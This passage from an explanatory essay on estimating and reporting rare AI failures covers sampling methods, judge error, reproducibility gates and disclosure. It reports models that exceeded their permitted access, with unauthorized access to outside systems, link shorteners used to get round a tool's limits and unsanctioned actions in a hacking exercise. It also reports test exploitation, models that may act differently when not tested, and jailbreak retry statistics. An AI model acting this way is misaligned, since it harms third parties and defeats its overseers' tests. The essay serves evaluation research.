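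An approach from statistical physics had more difficulty with the rarest words. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the approach to language models, on the grounds that events unseen in development are likely to appear at the scale of real use. Its sampler changes outputs a little at a time. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, it did well on moderately rare words but found no instances of words rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

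### Copying promising answers

An evaluator can pause a model partway through many answers and continue more of those that seem to be heading toward a failure, without altering the model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) group the unfinished answers by the model's internal activations at first, and later by a harmfulness score. They copy answers from sparse groups and drop some from crowded ones. If one answer that represents 1/1,000 of the total probability becomes four copies, each copy represents 1/4,000, so the estimate remains correct on average.

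The method gave modest gains on a tiny model that writes children's stories, where one story received a toxic ending about once in 80,000 runs. The best version needed about half as many samples as direct sampling. Grouping by the score alone needed more than twice as many as direct sampling, and random groups needed more than five times as many. Each estimate used 14,336 samples, and even with the best version, estimates varied between attempts by more than the rate itself.

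The method is more useful when evaluators later change what counts as a failure. All its samples come from the original model, so they remain valid under a new definition. For another story, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which made the event about seven times as common. Reusing samples from Angell and colleagues' steering method gave a new estimate that was 58 percent too low, because that method had steered its samples toward the old definition. Estimates from three of the four versions of Liu's method were within 3 percent on average.

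### Estimating a failure nobody has seen

Importance sampling gives an estimate of zero if it never finds a failure. Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, want a method that works even then. They are concerned about a model that behaves well until it detects some sign that it is no longer being tested, because testers may never guess what that sign is.

Wu and Hilton illustrate the idea with SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is computationally infeasible, but we can estimate the chance of getting that code as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random. They hope to reason similarly about a language model's internal workings.

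*Quadratic Logit Decomposition* splits the activations from just before a model outputs its next token into two parts: one along a direction that makes the rare token more likely, and one containing everything else. If the parts are independent, any first part can be combined with any second part, so 65,536 real runs give about 4.3 billion combinations. An evaluator can then calculate what share of these would produce the token, even if no real run did.

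Wu and Hilton tested this method on very small models, with one to four layers, and on tokens that the models output at rates between 1 in 1 billion and 1 in 100,000. It was more accurate than a baseline that stands in for direct sampling, but less accurate than importance sampling. They also adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known rates of other tokens, and an evaluator of a real model would have no known rates to fit it to.

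The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but it only makes them uncorrelated. Uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, particularly at their extremes. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that the method overestimated the probabilities of rare tokens, especially the rarest.

They propose *multilevel splitting*, which replaces one very rare event with a series of more common ones. Let s measure how close the model is to choosing the rare token, with s = 0 at the point where it does so, and let L₁ to L_K be rising thresholds that end at zero. Then

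P(failure) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_K₋₁)

At each stage, Parulekar and Liu keep the activations that pass a threshold, copy them, and shift the copies slightly at random without letting them fall below it. They then measure what fraction pass the next threshold. Multiplying the fractions from every stage gives the total probability, so nine stages with a 1 in 10 chance each give 1 in 1 billion.

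They do this with activations instead of text, so they have to assume a probability distribution for the activations. If that distribution is wrong about extreme values, the estimate will be wrong too. Some of the activations the procedure reaches may not correspond to any text a user could type.

### Whether to risk a high or a low estimate

Parulekar and Liu also changed how to score the estimates. Earlier scoring rules broke down when an estimate was zero, which happened often with importance sampling. For a true rate q and an estimate p, their rule gives a penalty of

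∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from q to p

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero. The exponent α sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, the two penalties are about equal. At α = 2, with ε close to zero, the penalty for an estimate ten times too low is 4.8 times the penalty for one ten times too high.

The best method depended on α. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Wu and Hilton's method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more, Wu and Hilton's method did best because its estimates tend to be high. A developer looking for catastrophic failures might prefer that bias, but a team that would have to investigate every false alarm might not.

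All this evidence comes from tiny models and single tokens. Wu and Hilton note that a developer worried about one particular token could filter it out. According to Parulekar and Liu, later work by Hilton and others estimates the probability of some rare events without sampling, and can outperform it. But that work covers networks with random weights, not trained language models.

### Which rates are within reach

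An evaluator with access to a model's weights can probably estimate the rate of harmful answers to one fixed prompt down to about 1 in 10,000 from several hundred samples. Researchers have checked lower rates only for simpler cases, such as toxic endings from a tiny story model at about 1 in 80,000 and single words at 1 in 1 billion. Evaluators without the weights can use the cross-entropy method, which needs only the model's answers.

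None of these experiments measured an agent using real tools. The rates of the rarest agent failures therefore still cannot be estimated unless the evaluator can identify a more common step that precedes them, such as opening a confidential file before leaking it.

For realistic failures, the judge's false alarms may limit how low a rate can be estimated before sampling does, because better sampling doesn't correct them. An unsafe version of the model makes this problem easier to fix, because it can produce enough flagged answers in a few hundred runs for a person to read them all and remove the false alarms.

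A gate can make estimation harder by deleting the failures that these methods start from. The cross-entropy method learns only from failures, and the steering method needs examples of harmful answers. A developer who kept the transcript of one leak at least knows what to look for, even if the leak did not recur in ten reruns.

How accurate an estimate must be depends on exposure. Suppose an evaluator estimates the leak rate at 1 in 1 million, to within a factor of ten. The company with 200 inboxes would expect between one leak every 10 years and one every 1,000 years, and might reasonably use the agent in either case. If the same estimate applied to every ChatGPT message, OpenAI would expect between 250 and 25,000 leaks a day, and might need a better estimate before deciding what to do.

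## What to report in place of pass or fail

A developer can decide not to delay a release over a leak that occurs in one run per million, and still record the leak. A reproducibility gate merges the decision to act on a failure with the decision to record it. The gate is meant to help staff decide which failures to pay for, fix first or hold a release over, but it also determines which failures anyone can count later.

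Chromium's developers don't let a flaky failure block a build, but their system still logs it, so researchers could count such failures later. OpenAI could similarly keep paying bounties only for prompt injections that work at least half the time, but also publish how many reports fell short of that threshold and how often each attack worked.

### What the count refers to

A number of failures means little without the number of runs and the rule for deciding which outputs count. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found published comparisons that ignored this. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, they re-examined a study in which one jailbreak method succeeded on 89 percent of harmful requests and a rival on 31 percent. The 89 percent came from sampling 392 responses to each request and scoring the one that looked most harmful, while the 31 percent came from scoring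 a single response to each. A request with a 1 percent chance of success per response has a 98 percent chance of at least one success in 392, so the two percentages can't show which method is better.

Retries alone can produce a high score. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2 7B, an old model, 50 times each at a very high temperature. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one response succeeded. An earlier study with the same requests but a different judge reported 31 percent for single responses and 88 percent for its best jailbreak.

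A gate also distorts comparisons between developers. If one developer counts every failure and another counts only those that pass a 1-of-10 rule, their "failure rates" measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining what a rate is meant to estimate before comparing it with another. They don't include counting discarded cases among their four recommendations, but they warn that researchers often can't repair a bad comparison afterward unless they kept very detailed logs. They also exempt testing that serves only as an "existence proof." One verified leak shows that the agent can leak, and it is worth recording even without a rate.

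The denominator should include only runs in which the failure could have happened. A model can't break into a real server, for example, in a run that gives it no way to reach one. Anthropic's first search for unauthorized access to outside systems found six such runs among 141,006, or one in 23,500. After a fourth incident brought the total to seven runs, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, which lowers the rate to one in 69 million. This 3,000-fold drop doesn't show that the models became that much safer. Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the broader search deliberately included many tests unrelated to hacking, and that only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed possible signs of internet access.

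### Attempts per prompt

NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated tests of language models. It asked for comments by March 31, 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and no final version appears to have come out since. Judging by the passages quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft contains some useful advice. It suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for each test item as well as totals, and it lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

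The Princeton researchers object that NIST's draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In their study of 14 models, they ran each task five times and found differences that a single run would have hidden. Developers can work on an agent's weak spots if it always fails the same tasks, but not if its failures are scattered. The researchers therefore want reports to include the variation between runs on each task. They also want worst-case outcomes and the range of severity, since an agent that rarely deletes a company's database may be less acceptable than one that often gets a format wrong.

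Five runs can reveal only fairly common inconsistency. A failure with a prompt-level rate of 5 percent has a 23 percent chance of appearing in five runs, and one with a rate of 1 percent has a 5 percent chance. For rare failures, it takes less compute to run many prompts once and then do several hundred reruns of each of the few that fail. These reruns measure how concentrated the failure is and do not determine whether it counts.

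NIST's report AI 800-3 describes a statistical method for separating the sources of variation in test scores and estimating how difficult each question is. NIST tried it on 22 models and three benchmarks. The method suits ordinary accuracy scores better than rare failures, because two or three failures are too few to fit its statistical model.

There is less official advice on the kinds of testing where gates matter most. The July best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes adversarial testing, agent evaluations and the interpretation of results. For agents, it refers readers to NIST's draft and other documents.

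### Judge errors and rejected cases

*Building strong safety evaluations* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, including how severe the harm would be. It summarizes such a test as the question, "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" The answer can be yes on one run and no on the next, so a report needs to give the number of yes and no answers.

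In separate advice, Anthropic recommends checking automated judges against expert labels, reporting how often the two agree, and reading a sample of transcripts by hand. For rare failures, the agreement rate by itself is nearly useless. If one output in 100,000 is a failure, a judge that never flags anything agrees with the experts 99.999 percent of the time. The report should instead give the judge's detection rate and false-alarm rate.

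A judge's false positive and false negative rates can differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two models both truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80 percent of the outputs from each. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each model, so the measured success rates are 60 and 46 percent. The researchers recommend reporting judge errors separately for each model.

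An evaluator can find out how many failures a judge misses by planting known failures among the outputs and counting how many the judge flags. Reading random unflagged outputs is far less efficient. If a person reads 1,000 of them and finds no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of missed failures is still 0.3 percent, which is 300 times a failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

A report can sort flagged cases into three levels. A case is *confirmed* if an independent reader upholds it or a system log shows it, *suspected* if readers disagree or the evidence is incomplete, and *rejected* if someone finds a specific reason to dismiss it, such as a misread log or a broken test environment. A case isn't rejected just because it didn't happen again.

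*ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a partial precedent. It tests AI agents that look for security holes while the target sends back misleading responses. Instead of pass or fail, it assigns each attempt one of four outcomes: grounded verification, unsupported closure, unreported verification or unresolved verification. Two AI judges read each of the 450 reports without knowing which model wrote it. They agreed on 416, and a third judge settled the other 34. Publishing these counts lets readers see how many verdicts were in dispute. A human expert also audited all 450 reports.

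OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly recommends that outside evaluators show which apparent successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgment. In its example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after reviewers threw out successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the test. A safety report could list discarded failures in the same way.

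The playbook also conflicts somewhat with OpenAI's bounty rule. OpenAI writes that a low success rate may still matter in practice if an attacker can afford to retry, and suggests reporting the expected cost per success. At 14 cents an attempt, roughly what the Best-of-N experiments cost, an attack that works 1 percent of the time costs $14 per success on average. The advice covers capabilities and safeguards, but OpenAI says it doesn't try to settle how outsiders should test for misaligned behavior, which leaves open how to report an agent that leaks a contract unprompted.

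### A specimen report

Suppose a developer runs an inbox agent once on each of 200,000 different requests, drawn at random from those that users send. An automated judge flags three runs as leaks. A second reader confirms two of them and rejects the third, in which the agent sent out a public price list. The developer then reruns the two prompts that led to leaks 1,000 times each. The agent never leaks again on prompt A but leaks 212 times on prompt B.

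Neither prompt passes a 50 percent gate, so under that rule the developer reports no confirmed failures in 200,000 runs. A reader who applies the rule of three to that statement will conclude that the failure rate is probably below 1.5 per 100,000. The fuller report might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Runs | 200,000, one per prompt, sampled from real requests |
| Flagged cases | 3: 2 confirmed, 0 suspected, 1 rejected (public document) |
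| Failure rate | 1 per 100,000 (95% interval: 0.12 to 3.6) |
| Reruns of prompt A | 0 failures in 1,000 (upper bound: 0.3%) |
| Reruns of prompt B | 212 failures in 1,000 (95% interval: 19% to 24%) |
| Judge error | Caught 90 of 100 planted leaks; 1 false alarm in 200,000 runs |
| Severity | Both leaks sent a confidential contract outside the company |
| Exposure | 100 million similar uses a year |
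| Expected failures | 1,000 a year (95% interval: about 120 to 3,600) |
| Check after release | Repeat the estimate on 1 million real runs |

The interval for the failure rate comes from the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. If a test of this size produces μ failures on average, the chance of seeing two or fewer is e^(−μ)(1 + μ + μ²/2). The upper limit for μ is 7.22, where that chance is 2.5 percent. The lower limit is 0.242, where the chance of seeing two or more is 2.5 percent. Dividing both limits by 200,000 gives an interval of 0.12 to 3.6 failures per 100,000.

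*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval of 74 to 89 percent. The interval in the specimen is far wider in relative terms, with an upper limit 30 times the lower one. It still rules out both ten failures a year and 100,000, though readers may find its width unsatisfying.

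The developer chose those two prompts because they had failed, so the reruns don't count toward the overall failure rate. Including them would give 214 failures in 202,000 runs, or 106 per 100,000, which is about a hundred times too high.

They are useful for deciding what to do next. A prompt like B leaks in about a fifth of its runs, so for each one that leaked in its single test run, about four others probably didn't. The developer can look for those among similar requests. Prompt A's failure rate is probably below 0.3 percent, so it is more likely that hundreds of prompts can each produce a leak like A's very occasionally. These are rough guesses, because there is only one example of each kind. Even if the developer finds and fixes every prompt like B, the remaining failure rate would still be about 0.5 per 100,000, or 500 leaks a year, with an interval from about 13 to 2,800 leaks.

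Judge error matters less here than the small number of failures. If the first judge and the second reader each catch 90 percent of leaks independently, both catch 81 percent, and the corrected rate is 1.2 per 100,000 instead of 1. If the second reader was wrong to reject the third case, the rate is 1.5. Both rates are well inside the published interval. The report includes the rejected case, so anyone who disagrees with the second reader can recalculate the rate.

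Users can also apply the same rate to their own exposure. A company that sorts 10,400 inboxes a year has about a 10 percent chance of at least one leak, or between 1 and 31 percent over the whole interval. This works only if the company's requests resemble the test prompts. Batalis (2026) similarly warns in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that a model that can spot errors added to a published laboratory protocol in a biology test can't necessarily help someone work out why an experiment failed.

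After release, a million real runs should contain about ten leaks, so a count of 100 would suggest that the test had missed something about real use. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a misuse monitor in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. On Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. A leak monitor with the same error rates would catch about eight of the ten leaks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so the flagged runs would need a second reading to identify the real leaks.

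### The work of reading and rerunning

The strongest practical objection to the fuller report is that it creates the work that gates are meant to avoid. The specimen has an unusually accurate judge. If the judge's false-alarm rate were 1 in 1,000, it would have flagged about 200 runs instead of three, and one person would need 50 hours to review them at 15 minutes each. At that pace, reading all of the tens of thousands of incidents that developers were reviewing in September 2026 would take years.

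Developers can report honestly on all the rejected cases by reading a random sample of them. Suppose a gate rejects 20,000 flagged runs and staff read a random 400, which takes 100 hours. If 32 are real failures, the developer can estimate that the 20,000 runs include about 1,600 real failures, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 1,100 to 2,200. A random sample could easily miss the single worst case, so staff should also read every case that the judge rates as severe.

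In the specimen, the 2,000 reruns add only 1 percent to the number of runs. If each run of a long agent task costs $1, the test costs $200,000 and the reruns $2,000. A developer with less money could rerun each prompt 100 times. This would still give a fairly good estimate of prompt B's rate, but if prompt A never failed in those reruns, its upper bound would fall only to 3 percent.

### Alarm over minor failures

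Publishing every confirmed failure could also make the serious ones harder to notice or frighten people over trivial ones. "A thousand leaks a year" sounds alarming even if none of the leaked documents is sensitive. It helps to report the severity of each failure and the total number of runs, including those without failures.

Anthropic separated cases by severity in October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior that Anthropic considered much less serious than its earlier cybersecurity incidents. In one, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. In another, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact.

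A developer that rates the severity of its own model's failures has an obvious interest in rating them low. The Princeton researchers had a language model check agents' transcripts against fixed rules, quote the evidence for each violation and rate its severity. The quoted evidence lets readers dispute the ratings. For the same reason, the researchers urge NIST to treat the release of transcripts as a prerequisite for meaningful safety evaluation of agents.

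### The temptation to test less

A developer that runs fewer tests will find fewer failures. If the specimen's developer had made only 20,000 runs, it would have had an 82 percent chance of seeing no leaks at all. It could then have put "zero failures" in its headline, which looks better than two.

Comparing upper bounds removes much of this advantage. No failures in 20,000 runs gives an upper bound of 15 per 100,000, while two failures in 200,000 runs gives an interval that ends at 3.6 per 100,000. A customer or regulator who requires the upper limit to be below 5 per 100,000 would accept the larger test with two failures and reject the smaller test with none. The developer would then have a reason to test more. It should also fix the number of runs in advance, so that it can't stop as soon as the results look good.

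This doesn't prevent a developer from choosing easy prompts or defining a leak very narrowly. It also doesn't help a candid developer whose competitors still use gates and report zero. Solving either problem requires a shared format or outside testers. The Princeton researchers point to aviation, where they credit enormous gains in safety to a common system that lets people report incidents anonymously.

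### Who should see the details

The details that are most useful to a developer can also be the most useful to an attacker. If prompt B were a jailbreak, publishing it would give everyone an attack that works one time in five. ISED suggests three levels of disclosure. Developers may need the full findings, including the vulnerabilities. Trusted bodies such as government institutes can receive sensitive material under appropriate controls. The public gets enough to understand the result, such as a general description of the test, without the prompts or techniques.

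Under this scheme, the developer can publish most of the specimen. The counts, intervals, judge errors and severity ratings help an attacker very little, so the developer would need to withhold only the prompts and transcripts. Anthropic did something similar with its lower-severity cases. It notified the government agencies whose websites were involved and briefed the White House, but it did not publicly name the affected organizations and gave fewer details than it otherwise would have.

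The same levels could also apply to reports from outside researchers whose attacks are too unreliable for a bounty. A researcher with a prompt injection that worked in 4 of 20 attempts could send the developer all 20 logs, with the model version and settings. The developer could decline to pay but record the report as confirmed, with its success rate, and include it in a published total. If the developer closes the case as "not reproducible," the researcher could take it to a government institute, since ISED named such institutes among the parties that could securely receive jailbreak methods. The researcher could also publish the success rate and a general description while withholding the attack text.

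### What developers disclose now

Some recent disclosures already include failures that a gate would have dropped. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately enabled and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent (95 percent interval, about 10 to 36 percent). A failure that occurs at that rate has about a 4 percent chance of passing a gate that requires it to appear in at least five of 10 runs. The rate is specific to that exercise and those settings, so it can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

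System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, also give some rates over individual transcripts. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 measures how often the model treats a situation as a test and lets that belief affect an important choice. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and the card gives the share that score 6 or higher. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this share was 43 percent for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. A transcript counts even if the behavior does not recur, but the cutoff merges weak signs of awareness (scores of 2 to 5) with none at all. Publishing the number of transcripts at each score would let readers choose a different cutoff. cheema also complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behavior.

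Broader risk reports are harder to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that expected harm from known misalignment is low. An outsider would need the failure rates, exposure and severity behind that claim to test it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the additional access that METR later received, so they could not have searched the underlying records for cases that Anthropic had set aside. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but made no redactions.

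Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists don't have to rely on the investigators' judgment. Publication would also make it easier to tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones. Cotra accepts limits on this. A METR report that Cotra helped write about an OpenAI incident described its methods in an appendix but left out the prompts and code.

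Preparing records to share can reveal failures before anyone outside reads them. Anthropic found the transcripts containing its fourth case of unauthorized access while gathering records to send to METR.
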